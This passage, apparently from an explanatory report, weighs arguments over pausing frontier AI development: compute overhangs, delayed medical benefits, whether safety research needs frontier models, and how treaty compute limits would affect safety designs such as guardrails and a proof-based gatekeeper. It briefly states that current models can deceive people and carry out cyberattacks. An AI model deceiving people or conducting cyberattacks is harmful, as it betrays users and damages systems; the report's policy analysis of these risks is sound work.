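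Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang reduces the benefit of a delay but need not cancel it. If a two-year pause begins when a milestone is a year away, and progress stored up during the pause lets developers reach the milestone three months after the pause ends, it arrives after 27 months instead of 12, which is still a 15-month delay. Governments can also lift a limit gradually or keep it permanently. Restricting algorithmic research too, as the treaty does, is a more complete remedy, but it makes the agreement more intrusive and harder to verify.

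### Lost benefits and the need for frontier models

Slowing AI would delay whatever good it does. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die during a two-year slowdown whom earlier cures would have saved, and far more would die during a 20-year halt.

Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using today's AI, and that narrower systems for drug discovery or medical diagnosis could continue to improve. They also argue that no benefit justifies a 10% chance of extinction. This argument supports a long halt only if the extra years would remove much of the risk. Gan's figures have the third year of safety research removing 8% of the original danger, and someone who accepts them has much less reason to support a twentieth year.

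Another objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Amodei thinks this was decisive in 2023, when doing safety research during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers now have plenty to learn from. But as Leike points out, these models are not really superhuman, and methods that work on them may fail on later models.

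That seems to favour waiting to stop until the danger is nearer. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once AI can automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is much harder to check than the training of new ones. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI may be close to automating AI research.

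### Which designs would gain most from extra time

The slowdowns in Greenblatt's plans would affect the designs by different amounts. The table gives the chance that each design is ready in time. It assumes a median time available of 2 years without a slowdown, and adds 6 months for Plan C and 2 years for Plan B. It keeps the usual spreads and assumes that the slowdown does not delay work on the designs themselves. The first two rows use the earlier guesses for LawZero, and the third is an invented case.

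| Design and median time needed | No slowdown | 6 months (Plan C) | 2 years (Plan B) | 10 years (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, 1.5 years | 63% | 77% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Frontier-scale agent, 4 years | 21% | 28% | 53% | 99% |
| Design that nobody has invented yet, 10 years | 3% | 4% | 8% | 66% |

A delay of a few months helps the guardrail most. A two-year delay helps the guardrail and the agent about equally, and only a very long halt does much for a design not yet invented. If the median time available is 9 months, two extra years raise the guardrail's chance from 21% to 89% and the agent's from 3% to 27%. A group that expects at most a short slowdown should therefore finish a design that is close to working rather than start on an ideal one.

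The treaty's rules would change this ranking because they restrict training whatever its purpose. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under the limit of 10²³ operations, LawZero could train an existing model that uses 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion more tokens, which might be enough for a guardrail. It could also train a 10-billion-parameter predictor from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and stay just below 10²⁴ operations. It could not build the frontier-scale agent, and inspectors would have to approve its new training method for any run above 10²² operations.

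Dalrymple's gatekeeper would lose less under the treaty because its proof tools are mostly ordinary software, the AI that searches for proofs already exists, and the slowest part is getting experts to describe the world and agree on what counts as harm. His original plan also depended on competitors agreeing to wait for up to 15 years, and the treaty would provide that agreement.

At the same sixfold yearly gain, a halt would let a weight-sparse network that needs 100 times as much compute as a dense one catch up in 2.6 years. But its developers would need training runs far above 10²⁴ operations, and the treaty might count their efforts to make sparse training more efficient as banned research. OpenAI's researchers want a sparse model about as capable as GPT-3, which could probably fit within the limits. Anything larger would need an exemption, and inspectors would then have to distinguish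 work on a safer design from a rival's attempt to use the same exemption to get ahead.
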